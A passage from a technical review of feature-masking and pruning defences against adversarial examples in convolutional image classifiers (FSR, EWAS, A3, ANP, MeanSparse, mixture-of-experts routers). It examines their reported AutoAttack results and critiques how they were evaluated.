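Recalibration also adds three convolutional layers and a loss term, so greater capacity could account for part of the gain. The version without separation applies the recalibration network to the entire feature map, without distinguishing robust from non-robust elements, and still achieves 59% of FSR's improvement under AutoAttack and 74% under the ensemble. Kim and colleagues explain that a network given the whole map can satisfy the recalibration loss using evidence that was already robust. That would explain why this version improves less than full FSR, but not why it still achieves most of the improvement.

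Kim and colleagues also tried recalibrating the smallest activations, which gave 46.42% under the ensemble, and a random selection, which gave 46.77%. Both did worse than recalibrating all activations (47.60%), which suggests that the learned scores select something meaningful.

FSR's drop in clean accuracy seems to come from training f⁻ to support one particular wrong class. With y′ in the separation loss set to the most likely wrong class, clean accuracy was 81.46% and ensemble accuracy 48.34%. When the auxiliary classifier instead had to give every class the same probability for f⁻, clean accuracy was 85.16%, compared with 85.02% for the plain network, and ensemble accuracy was 47.90%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the absence of malicious activations in normal images, which leaves the module nothing to repair, but this is also true of the second version, which loses no clean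 accuracy.

### One multiplier per element

FSR scores single elements, whereas CAS and CIFS multiply a whole channel by one number. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* reports that an attack changes only some of the elements in each channel's feature map. This favours scoring elements individually, because a single multiplier for the channel suppresses the undisturbed elements along with the disturbed ones.

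Element-wise activation scaling (EWAS) is otherwise very close to CAS. It flattens the layer's output into a vector and feeds it to a linear probe, which has a weight for each element for each class. It then reshapes the weights for one class into a mask and multiplies the layer's output by it. As in CAS, the chosen class is the true class in training and the probe's predicted class at test time.

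This design makes poor use of the observation behind it. The probe's weights are fixed after training, so ten classes give only ten masks. If an attack disturbs the top left of one cat photo and the bottom right of another, EWAS multiplies the activations of both by the same numbers if the probe predicts the same class for them. It can learn which positions are generally reliable for cats, but it can't locate the disturbance in a given image. FSR can try to, because its Separation Net computes new scores for each image.

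*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* reports, as its main result, 82.35% accuracy under the C&W attack, only 2.4 points below clean accuracy. The table shows the effect of increasing λ, the weight of the probe's loss in training.

| λ | Clean | C&W | PGD-20 | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 84.73% | 82.35% | 64.84% | 65.78% |
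| 0.1 | 84.67% | 60.83% | 53.77% | 62.09% |
| 1 | 83.61% | 49.30% | 47.45% | 61.77% |

At λ = 0.01, C&W does far less damage than the single-step FGSM, so 82.35% can't be the network's real robustness. The results for CAS with TRADES showed the same warning sign. As λ rises, most of the apparent robustness disappears, although clean accuracy hardly changes. Similarly, in Yan and colleagues' results, CAS looked most robust when the attack left out the probes. If the attacks on EWAS used the training loss, the probe had almost no influence on them at λ = 0.01.

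The designers also ran two components of AutoAttack, Square Attack and a margin-based version of PGD. CAS, which uses a single multiplier per channel, kept 65.31% accuracy, slightly more than the 63.22% for EWAS. Neither figure is credible as a measure of robustness, because both earlier groups had measured less than 45% for CAS on ResNet-18 with AutoAttack or parts of it. EWAS therefore provides no reliable evidence that scaling individual elements is better than scaling channels.

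CAS and CIFS were designed to make attacked images produce activations more like those of clean images. In the EWAS network, however, the two kinds of image produced more different activations than in the other networks, which is hard to reconcile with that reasoning. Its designers suggest that this may be a new route to robustness, but given how the attacks failed, it could equally be a sign that the network is hard to attack with gradients.

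### Matching repaired features to clean ones

FSR's recalibration loss measures only whether the repaired features lead to the right label. Many different features could do that, including, for an image of a cat, some that look nothing like a real cat's. A stricter loss would compare the attacked image's features with those of the same image before the attack, which are available during training.

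FTA2C, a module that Gao, Liu and colleagues published in *Neural Networks* in 2026, takes this approach. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, it uses a Gumbel-softmax mask like FSR's and refines recalibration by aligning the features of clean and adversarial examples more closely.

In ResNet-18, FSR adds 1.26 million parameters to the original 11.17 million, while FTA2C adds 10.71 million, which almost doubles the size of the network. Gonçalves and colleagues trained both modules on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of adversarial training and two backbones. Under AutoAttack, FTA2C did better than FSR in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. Its largest advantage was 1.18 points, for ResNet-18 with TRADES (48.68% against 47.50%), and the other two were below 0.1 points. Alignment may still be useful, but these results give little reason to add so many parameters for it.

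### Turning channels down instead of off

Gonçalves and colleagues make the related complaint that the recalibration networks in FSR and FTA2C are built from the same kind of layers as the backbone, so it is hard to tell whether these networks repair features or just add capacity. Their own module, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), only rescales the channels, without a recalibration network.

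Gonçalves and colleagues took the idea from methods for detecting images unlike anything in the training data. One, ASH, deletes small activations and enlarges the rest. A later one, SCALE, did better by deleting nothing and enlarging every activation by a factor that depends on how much of the total comes from the largest ones. Gonçalves and colleagues regard adversarial examples as another kind of unusual input. They could not reuse SCALE's formula directly, because its exponential factor can become very large and because selecting the largest activations is the operation that made k-WTA's gradients useless to PGD.

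A3 first computes a mask with one multiplier per channel. It pools the channels, multiplies the result by a learned matrix W_m and applies the Gumbel-softmax function with τ = 0.1:

m = Mask(W_m · GAP(z))

For 512 channels the matrix has about 262,000 entries, which is nearly all that A3 adds to the network. The module doesn't multiply the channels by this mask. It uses the mask to measure how much of the layer's total activation the selected channels account for:

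a_c = Σ_h Σ_w |z_{c,h,w}|, s₁ = Σ_c a_c, s₂ = Σ_c a_c · m_c

f_m = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Since s₂ can't exceed s₁, the factor f_m lies between 0 and 1. Every channel then gets a scaling value, which is f_m for the selected channels and 1 − f_m for the others:

Scale = f_m · m + (1 − f_m) · (1 − m)

Finally, the module computes an attenuated and an amplified output, which differ only in one sign:

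z_att = z · (1 − Scale) and z_amp = z · (1 + Scale)

The network uses the attenuated output to classify images. It needs the amplified one only for training.

The attacked cat photo from the first section has average activations of 2, 1 and 3. If each feature map is 4×4, the summed activations are 32, 16 and 48, so s₁ is 96. If the mask selects only the third channel, s₂ is 48 and f_m = ln 49 / ln 97 ≈ 0.85. The selected channel has a scaling value of 0.85 and the other two have 0.15.

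| Output | Multipliers | Activations | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Removal | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Attenuated | 0.85, 0.85, 0.15 | 1.70, 0.85, 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| Amplified | 1.15, 1.15, 1.85 | 2.30, 1.15, 5.55 | 0.10 | 6.24 |

Attenuation is more cautious than removal, and it restores the right answer here by a smaller margin. The same selection would be a mistake on the genuine dog photo with activations 0.5, 1 and 3. Both methods would then favour "cat", removal by 0.70 and attenuation by 0.22, so attenuation would leave less for other channels to make up.

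Because of the logarithm, the selected channel keeps only 15% of its strength while the others keep 85%, even though it accounts for exactly half of the total activation. The contrast grows with larger totals. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500, the selected channels keep 10% and the others keep 90%. Attenuation in A3 is therefore often close to removal.

The formula also behaves oddly in some cases. If s₁ is 1,000 and the selected channels account for less than about 3% of it, f_m falls below 0.5, and the module shrinks the unselected channels more than the selected ones. If a mask selected every channel or none, the attenuated output would be zero everywhere. Training presumably steers the mask away from both extremes.

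### Training with a deliberately worse output

Nothing in these formulas makes the mask select harmful channels rather than useful ones. That has to come from training, and it is here that A3 uses the amplified output, as an example of what the network should avoid. The ranking loss compares the attenuated prediction for the attacked image x′ with the amplified prediction for the clean image x:

L_rank = max(CE(p_att(x′), y) − CE(p_amp(x), y), 0)

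If the cross-entropy is 1.2 for the attenuated prediction and 0.8 for the amplified one, the loss is 0.4. Training can reduce it by improving the attenuated prediction or by making the amplified one worse. The loss is zero once the amplified prediction is the worse of the two.

The contrastive loss compares logit vectors using their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

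L_cl = −log [ e^{sim(l_att(x′), l_att(x))/τ_cl} / (e^{sim(l_att(x′), l_att(x))/τ_cl} + e^{sim(l_att(x′), l_amp(x))/τ_cl}) ]

This loss pulls the attenuated logits for the attacked image towards those for the clean image and pushes them away from the amplified logits. So A3 also aligns clean and attacked images, but at the network's output. Gonçalves and colleagues set τ_cl to 10, which keeps the loss between 0.60 and 0.80 whatever the logits are, so the pressure is gentle. They give this loss a weight of 5 and the ranking loss a weight of 1.

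They then removed or replaced each loss for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full A3 | 84.37% | 47.28% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 83.57% | 46.70% |
| Without the ranking loss | 83.49% | 45.41% |
| Ranking loss without the cut-off at zero | 84.29% | 46.84% |
| Ranking loss replaced by CE(p_att(x′), y) | 84.05% | 46.73% |
| Ranking loss replaced by −CE(p_amp(x), y) | 11.19% | 7.80% |

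Leaving out the ranking loss costs 1.87 points, the largest effect of any single loss apart from the last row, where training collapsed. (A network can make −CE(p_amp(x), y) as low as it likes by becoming ever more confident in wrong answers.)

The fifth row replaces the ranking loss with the ordinary cross-entropy on attacked images, which plain adversarial training already minimises. Adding it again gives classification more weight relative to the contrastive loss and doesn't involve the amplified output. That alone recovers 1.32 of the 1.87 points. The comparison with amplified features, which Gonçalves and colleagues present as the central idea of the ranking loss, accounts for the remaining 0.55.

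Classifying with the amplified output also does less harm than one might expect after such training. It still gives 84.16% clean accuracy and 45.92% under AutoAttack, only 1.36 points below the attenuated output. Amplifying the selected channels more strongly during training lowered robust accuracy.

Replacing the Gumbel-softmax mask with a hard threshold lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 47.28% to 46.83% for ResNet-18 and from 51.62% to 49.82% for WideResNet-34-10. As with FSR, a hard threshold would leave the matrix W_m untrained unless a substitute gradient was used. If none was used, a mask from a random matrix came within half a point of the learned mask's accuracy on ResNet-18.

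FSR and A3 both did best when placed after ResNet-18's last block. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under all three attacks (FGSM, PGD and C&W).

| Position | FSR | A3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block 1 | 44.89% | 48.58% |
| Block 2 | 45.28% | 47.71% |
| Block 3 | 46.33% | 47.85% |
| Block 4 | 48.34% | 51.04% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 46.91% | 38.47% |

Kim and colleagues give the same reason as Bai and colleagues did for CAS, that deep layers are more closely related to the classes. This explanation is less convincing for A3, because a module after block 1 scored 47.02% under AutoAttack, almost as much as one after block 4. Using two A3 modules together reduced even clean accuracy, to 71.13%.

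### Removal against attenuation in A3

Gonçalves and colleagues compare four outputs of the same module, which is the comparison most directly relevant to removal. One output keeps only the channels that the mask selects, and another removes only those channels.

| Output | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected channels only, z · m | 32.40% | 15.13% |
| Selected channels removed, z · (1 − m) | 85.04% | 46.55% |
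| Amplified | 84.16% | 45.92% |
| Attenuated | 84.37% | 47.28% |

The mask clearly separates useful channels from less useful ones. Attenuation beats removal by 0.73 points under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues take this result as support for Kim and colleagues' view that discarding non-robust features is suboptimal.

They don't say whether they trained the two removal versions separately, but the first row suggests they did not. A network trained to classify images from z · m could learn to select the useful channels, and would then reach far more than 32.40% on clean images. They also list the two versions as "modes" of the module alongside the amplified output, which certainly belongs to the trained network.

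If so, the test was biased against removal. A3 sits after ResNet-18's last block, so only pooling and a linear layer follow. Multiplying all channels by a common factor has almost no effect on that layer's ranking of the classes. Attenuation therefore differs from removal in leaving the selected channels a small share of their influence, such as the 0.15 against 0.85 in the example above. The linear layer's weights had adjusted to that small share throughout training. Deleting it at test time could cause a 0.73-point drop even if a network trained with removal from the start would have done equally well. In the same network, leaving every channel at full strength gave 46.72%, so removal was also slightly worse than doing nothing.

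Removing the selected channels gave higher clean accuracy than attenuating them, 85.04% against 84.37%. This suggests that the channels did not hold valuable evidence, because deleting such evidence should hurt accuracy most on clean images, where no attack has corrupted it.

Other results also suggest that A3 works by coming close to removal. Gonçalves and colleagues plotted activation strengths and found a group of weak activations that appeared only for attacked images. Attenuation pushed this group almost to zero. The researchers also tried linear, quadratic and exponential formulas for f_m, each in two versions that swapped the roles of the selected and unselected channels. These reached AutoAttack accuracies of 46.13% to 46.86%, compared with 46.88% and 47.28% for the two logarithmic versions. When the selected channels account for half of the total activation, the logarithm creates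 the sharpest contrast of the four formulas, and the linear formula creates none. The least gentle scaling therefore gave the best results, though some versions differed only slightly.

FSR provides the better evidence for repair, because its removal version was apparently trained separately and still scored 1.45 points lower. But that version also had fewer layers and one fewer loss term. A fair test would train a removal network with the same extra losses, add as many parameters to its backbone as the recalibration network uses, and repeat the training several times. Neither paper reports such a test or the variation between training runs, which could be as large as the differences of 0.59 and 0.73 points measured within a single trained network.

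## Do fixed masks and trained routers do better?

CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 all compute their masks from the image, so an attacker who changes the image can also change the mask. Pruning prevents this by deleting the same channels or weights for every image. MeanSparse keeps all channels but uses fixed thresholds to remove small variations in their activations. Mixture-of-experts networks still select channels for each image, but their training is meant to make that selection robust. Adversarial pruning produced one of the larger gains in this literature, though only against PGD and transferred adversarial images. Under adaptive attacks, MeanSparse was less robust than the networks it was added to, although it had appeared to set robustness records.

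### What a fixed mask takes away from the attacker

When an attacker changes the image x, a masked activation m_c·z_c can change in two ways:

∂(m_c·z_c)/∂x = m_c·∂z_c/∂x + z_c·∂m_c/∂x

The attack on the first probe in CAS exploited ∂m_c/∂x, the effect of the image on the mask, which ordinary PGD often misses. If the mask is fixed, ∂m_c/∂x is zero, so leaving it out doesn't weaken PGD.

A fixed mask can be folded into the network's weights. Multiplying channel c by 0.5 has the same effect as halving the next layer's weights for that channel, and multiplying it by 0 has the same effect as deleting its filter. The result is an ordinary network, so PGD and AutoAttack work as well on it as on any other network of its kind.

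The drawback of a fixed mask is that it has to suit every image. In the toy network from the first section, the mask (1, 0.5, 0) corrected the attacked cat photo but made the network misclassify a genuine dog photo. Retraining the remaining weights can reduce such losses if the other channels can learn to detect dogs. Random Mask also used a fixed pattern but chose it at random, whereas the pruning methods learn what to delete.

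### Removing channels under attack

An attack changes some internal features far more than others. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define the vulnerability of feature k as the average distance between its values on clean images x and their attacked versions x′:

v_k = E|z_k(x) − z_k(x′)|

If a feature's values are 1.0, 0.4 and 2.0 on three clean images and 1.3, 0.4 and 1.4 on the attacked versions, the distances are 0.3, 0 and 0.6, and the feature's vulnerability is their mean, 0.3. Averaging the vulnerabilities over the features in each layer and then over the layers gives the distortion of the whole network.

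Adversarial Neural Pruning (ANP) gives each channel a survival probability π_k and draws its multiplier during training from

m_k = σ((1/τ)·(log(π_k/(1 − π_k)) + log(u/(1 − u))))

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and τ is a temperature. This is the same noisy, steep sigmoid as in FSR, because log(u/(1 − u)) has the same distribution as the difference between two Gumbel numbers. The difference is that FSR computes a score from each image, while π_k belongs to the channel.

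The method is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each π_k instead of a single value. It starts from a prior belief that almost no channel should survive. With the setting that Madaan and colleagues use, the prior gives an average survival probability of about 0.01%. Training then minimises

E_q[−log p(y | x′; θ·m)] + β·KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the learned distribution, p is the prior, and KL measures how far apart they are. Training keeps a channel only if this reduces the loss on attacked images by more than the KL penalty it adds. A larger β deletes more channels.

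This objective doesn't include vulnerability, so ANP prunes channels that contribute too little under attack, whether or not the attack distorts them. Madaan and colleagues penalise distortion with a separate vulnerability suppression (VS) loss, which they add when training the weights. They tested ANP and the VS loss separately on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and 40 steps of PGD.

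| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 87.50% | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| With VS loss only | 87.44% | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| With ANP only | 88.36% | 55.63% | 0.022 |
| With both (ANP-VS) | 88.18% | 56.21% | 0.016 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across runs was 0.9 points for adversarial training and 0.1 for ANP-VS, too small to account for the gain of 6.4 points. On CIFAR-100, ANP-VS raised robust accuracy from 19.07% to 22.35%.

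Madaan and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower distortion, but their own figures don't support this well. The VS loss and ANP reduced distortion by almost the same amount, yet ANP improved robust accuracy more than three times as much. A VGG-16 that they pruned with normal training had lower distortion than the adversarially trained network (0.037 against 0.050), but its robust accuracy was 14.30%. A Bayesian network with adversarial training had a higher distortion, 0.267, yet its robust accuracy was 51.87%.

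The lower distortion of ANP-VS doesn't show that its surviving features are more stable, because distortion depends on scale. Dividing a layer's activations by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces that layer's distortion by 90%. Pruning also lowers the average automatically, since a deleted feature has a distortion of zero. ANP-VS removes 76.5% of the units. Removing that share at random from every layer and leaving the rest unchanged would lower distortion from 0.050 to about 0.012, which is below the 0.016 measured for ANP-VS.

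A control experiment gives a better argument for learning the mask under attack. Madaan and colleagues first learned a pruning mask with normal training, froze it and then trained the remaining network adversarially. It was only slightly more robust than an unpruned network and had lower clean accuracy, so having fewer channels explains little of the gain from learning the mask under attack. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether sparser networks are more robust, and this result suggests that the answer depends on how one chooses what to remove.

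Even so, the 6.4-point gain probably overstates what the mask and the VS loss add. ANP-VS starts from a normally trained network, and adversarial training alone, starting from such a network, reached 52.25%. ANP-VS beats that baseline by 4.0 points. A version that instead learned its masks with the variational information bottleneck removed about as many units but reached only 53.41%, 1.2 points above the same baseline.

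### How strong was the attack on ANP?

A fixed set of deleted channels doesn't switch, so the usual worry about masks, that the attack has no information about how to switch them, doesn't apply. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 40 barely changed ANP-VS's accuracy, from 56.21% to 56.16%. A black-box attack using images transferred from an adversarially trained network did less damage than the white-box attack, leaving accuracy at 71.44%.

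The figure for the undefended network is more troubling, because it suggests that the attack probably missed adversarial examples for about one image in seven. A VGG-16 with normal training and no pruning classified 13.79% of images correctly under PGD, and 13.68% after 1,000 steps. The normally trained ResNet-18s in earlier sections scored almost 0% at 8/255, a limit only slightly higher than the 0.03 used here.

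Very large logits could cause this by making the gradient vanish, in which case more steps wouldn't help. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident, so PGD may have worked properly on them, but the 1,000-step test can't confirm that. The versions of PGD in AutoAttack were designed partly to handle this problem. ANP-VS predates AutoAttack, and the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't list it for CIFAR-10. Its advantage over adversarial training is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single type of white-box attack.

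### Choosing which weights to prune

*Masking Adversarial Damage* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2022) instead prunes to shrink a trained network without making it less robust, because adversarial training tends to need large networks that small devices can't run easily. Its method, MAD, uses one multiplier per weight, so it can remove part of a filter without deleting the whole channel.

The method builds on a classic pruning technique called Optimal Brain Damage. If one changes a network's weights by a small amount Δw, the loss changes by approximately

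ΔL ≈ gᵀΔw + ½·ΔwᵀHΔw

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. At the end of ordinary training the gradient is close to zero, so only the curvature matters. Deleting a single weight w_k then increases the loss by ½·w_k²·H_kk. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 costs 0.2 to remove, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 costs 0.5. Pruning by size alone would remove the second weight, although it is the more important of the two.

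This reasoning fails on attacked images. Even an adversarially trained network misclassifies many of them, so the gradient of the loss is not close to zero. Lee and colleagues therefore leave the weights alone and first optimise a soft mask, with multipliers between 0 and 1, to make the loss on attacked images as low as possible. They then apply the formula around the masked network. With m* as the optimised mask, the "adversarial saliency" of a set of weights is

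½·[w·(1 − m*)]ᵀ H [w·(1 − m*)]

Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, this accounts for how weights interact. Suppose the mask changes two weights by 1 and −1, each weight has a curvature of 1, and the term that links them is 0.9. Their combined saliency would be 1 if they were treated separately, but it is only 0.1 when the linking term is included, because the two changes largely cancel.

For a ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights, the full Hessian would have about 125 trillion entries. Lee and colleagues approximate it using products of first derivatives and keep only blocks of related weights.

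MAD keeps weights with high saliency and prunes those with low saliency. If the optimised mask leaves a weight at full strength, then 1 − m* is zero for that weight and so is its contribution to the saliency. Read literally, the formula would prune a weight because the network needs all of it. The rule makes more sense if most of the optimised multipliers are well below 1.

Lee and colleagues report that MAD prunes adversarially trained networks without loss of robustness and does better than earlier adversarial pruning methods. Their claim is about saving memory and computation, so even if it holds, it doesn't show that a mask makes a network more robust.

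They also found that weights in the first layer are highly sensitive to adversarial examples. Even so, the CAS and FSR defences worked best when placed near the end of the network. The two findings are compatible because a network can need weights that are sensitive.

RobustBench gives AutoAttack results for two other pruned networks. HYDRA, a pruned WideResNet-28-10, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and a ResNet-18 pruned by dynamic network rewiring has 40.41%. An unpruned WideResNet-28-10 trained with additional unlabelled images has 59.53%. These results give no sign that pruning adds robustness, though the comparison is not controlled.

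### MeanSparse: ignoring small variations

MeanSparse, which RobustBench dates to June 2024, is an addition to a network that has already had adversarial training. It needs no further training of the weights. For each channel c, it uses the channel's mean μ_c and a threshold T_c and replaces an activation a with

a′ = μ_c if |a − μ_c| ≤ T_c, and a′ = a otherwise.

With a mean of 1.0 and a threshold of 0.3, activations of 0.9 and 1.2 both become 1.0, while an activation of 2.0 stays as it is. If an attack raises an activation from 1.0 to 1.2, the later layers still receive 1.0. The designers argue that these small variations matter little for accuracy but carry much of an attack's effect.

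The thresholds are fixed, but the mask depends on the activations. The rule is a′ = μ_c + m·(a − μ_c), where m is 0 inside the band and 1 outside it, so an attacker can change the mask by moving an activation across the edge of the band. For example, raising an activation from 1.29 to 1.31 moves the output from 1.0 to 1.31, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.31. The slope inside the band is zero, so the gradient PGD uses does not reflect this jump, much as with k-WTA.

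BPDA is the obvious remedy, and the simplest substitute for the operator is the identity function. The gradient then shows which way to push a blocked activation, even if the first few steps have no visible effect.

RobustBench lists results for three MeanSparse networks, including tests that combined BPDA with both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. The "backbone" is the same adversarially trained network without MeanSparse.

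| Dataset and backbone | Backbone, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse raises accuracy under the standard AutoAttack by 1.0 to 2.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Its designers presented the increase from 71.07% to 72.08% as a new record. On ImageNet, they reported a much smaller increase, from 59.56% to 59.64%.

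With BPDA, all three gains over the backbones on the CIFAR datasets become deficits. The deficits of 0.6 and 0.4 points are too small to prove that MeanSparse is harmful, since a better attack might also lower the backbone's score slightly. The deficit of 2.1 points on RaWideResNet-70-16 is harder to explain this way. The operator may be discarding useful evidence, or its jumps may be amplifying some perturbations.

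In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked MeanSparse networks second and seventh on CIFAR-10 and second on CIFAR-100. These positions mostly reflect the strength of the backbones. Both second-placed networks rank directly below their own backbones, and the seventh-placed network ranks three places below its backbone. RobustBench ranks networks by the best known robust accuracy, but MeanSparse would lead both lists if they used the standard AutoAttack figure.

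This collapse was much smaller than that of k-WTA with adversarial training, probably because of the order of training. The k-WTA network trained with its mask in place, whereas MeanSparse is added after adversarial training. By then the backbone has already learned from effective attacks, and the operator can't undo all of that learning.

Stable Neural ODE, which is not a mask but was also added to an adversarially trained network, followed the same pattern. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under the standard AutoAttack, compared with 66.58% for its backbone. The best available estimate fell to 64.20% when the evaluation also included adversarial images computed on the backbone. As with SAP, ignoring the defence helped the attacker.

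### Choosing features by their consistency

*Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021) selects features in the penultimate layer for each image. Like CAS and CIFS, it is based on the observation that attacks mostly cause false activations there. Its module searches the neighbourhood of the input with further small perturbations, called counter-adversarial attacks, and selects features according to how consistent their activations remain, rather than using a probe to predict which features are false.

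In the toy network, the attacked cat photo has activations of 2, 1 and 3. Suppose a counter-attack changes them to 1.9, 1.0 and 1.4. The third activation depends heavily on the exact perturbation, so the method would discard it and get the right answer from the other two. An activation caused by real content in the image should survive small pixel changes better than one an attacker carefully constructed.

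Ozfatura and colleagues report that some subset of the features bridges the gap between clean and robust accuracy. On its own, this is weak evidence for a defence, because someone who knows the right label could find a suitable subset for almost any image. In the toy network, for example, keeping only the first channel favours "cat" and keeping only the third favours "dog", whatever the image shows. The defence depends on whether the consistency test can find a suitable subset without the label.

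An adaptive attack would also target the test itself, by looking for an image whose false activations stay high throughout the neighbourhood that the defence searches, or one where the search disturbs the true features instead. PGD would have to account for the search, which is itself an optimisation that runs whenever the network classifies an image. An attack on the ordinary penultimate layer alone would omit the search.

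### Training a router to select channels

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains several groups of units, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that selects which experts to use for each input. In the convolutional version relevant here, each expert is a subset of a layer's channels, so the router's selection is a hard channel mask. This is usually done to save computation, since the network can store many channels but compute only a few for each image.

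In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that standard adversarial training, which works for ordinary convolutional networks, was not effective for mixture-of-experts ones. Their alternative, AdvMoE, alternates between training the router and training the experts, both adversarially.

Training the router and experts together is likely to be difficult. If each of 16 layers has two experts and the router picks one per layer, an image can take any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes through the network. An attack can divert a cat photo to experts that were rarely trained on cats, and these may misclassify it even if its features are barely disturbed. Adversarial training should teach those experts to handle the diverted photo. But if the router changes at the same time, the next attacked cat photo may take a different route and miss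 the experts trained to handle it. The router also learns from the performance of experts that are themselves changing.

Alternating training holds either the router or the experts fixed while the other learns. The experts can then adapt to the attacked images the router sends them, and the router can learn which experts classify attacked images best. The route still depends on the image, so an attacker can target the router just as they can target the probes in CAS and CIFS.

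An attack on the final prediction alone may therefore be too weak to test an MoE network. As with CAS, a serious test would also attack the router separately. Because there are finitely many routes, an attacker could also choose a harmful one in advance and search for an image that takes it. Comparing attacks with and without the route held fixed would measure how much harm comes from diverting the image. *Robust Experts* (2025) continues this line of work by studying the effect of adversarial training on convolutional networks with sparse MoE layers.

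### What each design gives up

A fixed mask uses the same channels for every image and removes some of the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ANP-VS was more robust than plain adversarial training until it had removed about 80% of the units. Beyond that point, both clean and robust accuracy fell, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to lower capacity and the loss of robust features.

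A router avoids this loss because a channel that is useless for recognising cats remains available for dogs. Routing saves computation but not storage, since every expert has to be stored in case the router selects it, while pruning saves both. The feature maps of ANP-VS took up 12.3% of the original memory on CIFAR-10, and the network needed 2.4 times fewer operations.

Selecting channels for each image also makes robustness harder to measure. RobustBench invites researchers to submit better attacks and adaptive evaluations. For HYDRA and the other pruned network, the best known robust accuracy is still the AutoAttack figure. It is 2.2 to 3.1 points below the AutoAttack figure for the three MeanSparse networks, and for a DenseNet-121 with k-WTA it is 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. Attackers may have studied the pruned networks less, but those networks also have no switching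 mechanism that AutoAttack could miss.

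## How much do masks add to adversarial training?

CAS, CIFS and FSR are all used in adversarially trained networks, and the adversarial training provides most of the robustness. The masks add little, and some may even reduce robustness. When Gonçalves and colleagues tested the main modules side by side in 2026, CAS and CIFS made an adversarially trained ResNet-18 slightly less robust under AutoAttack. FSR added 1.6 percentage points, and A3, their own module, added 3.0. CAS and CIFS had done better in their designers' tests, partly because the networks without masks in those tests had been trained for too long.

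### Masks without adversarial training

The evidence that these modules improve robustness comes from adversarially trained networks. For CAS with normal training, Bai and colleagues claim only higher clean accuracy. Yan and colleagues trained CIFS networks both normally and adversarially to plot their activations, but they report robust accuracies only for the adversarially trained ones. Kim and colleagues present FSR as an addition to adversarial training and test it with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

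Under PGD-20, a ResNet-18 reaches 46.6% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone and 51.2% when the CIFS mask is added. Adversarial training alone therefore achieves about nine tenths of the combined accuracy.

The modules would probably fail without adversarial training. A probe in a normally trained network is also a normally trained classifier, and its inputs are the same channels that a small perturbation already controls. An attacker who can fool the final layer can probably fool the probe too, and the mask then supports the wrong class. FSR's separation loss trains the module to identify which elements support the network's most likely mistake, but with clean images alone, these would not be the mistakes that an attack causes. A3's ranking and contrastive losses both take an attacked image as input, so A3 can't be trained as designed without generating attacks.

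### The 2026 comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs on images attacked with 10 steps of PGD at 8/255. They used the official code and recommended settings for the competing modules. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack (AA) for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training (AT), TRADES or MART.

| Module | AT, clean | AT, AA | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AA | MART, clean | MART, AA |
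| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.04% | 44.28% | 84.02% | 46.98% | 81.92% | 45.88% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 43.40% | 83.19% | 45.12% | 80.89% | 43.75% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 43.65% | 81.34% | 45.39% | 81.01% | 44.06% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 45.92% | 83.46% | 47.50% | 83.21% | 46.16% |
| FTA2C | 82.35% | 45.42% | 83.97% | 48.68% | 82.16% | 45.69% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 47.28% | 83.77% | 49.27% | 82.69% | 47.29% |

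With standard adversarial training, every module also lowers clean accuracy, by 0.7 points for A3 and 4.4 for CIFS. CAS and CIFS therefore lower both clean and robust accuracy.

The comparison also includes other kinds of methods, such as RiFT, which fine-tunes an adversarially trained network and has no mask. RiFT reached 46.21%, 48.24% and 46.31% under AutoAttack with the three kinds of training, beating FSR each time.

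Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the test with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With three kinds of training, that makes 18 combinations. Averaging the differences from the plain network over all 18 gives a steadier estimate than any single column. In this table, EMFF is a module that merges features from several layers according to how uncertain each is.

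| Module | Average change under AutoAttack (points) | More robust than the plain network in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAS | −1.25 | 0 of 18 |
| CIFS | −1.11 | 0 of 18 |
| FTA2C | +0.13 | 11 of 18 |
| FSR | +0.21 | 14 of 18 |
| EMFF | +1.32 | 17 of 18 |
| A3 | +2.28 | 18 of 18 |

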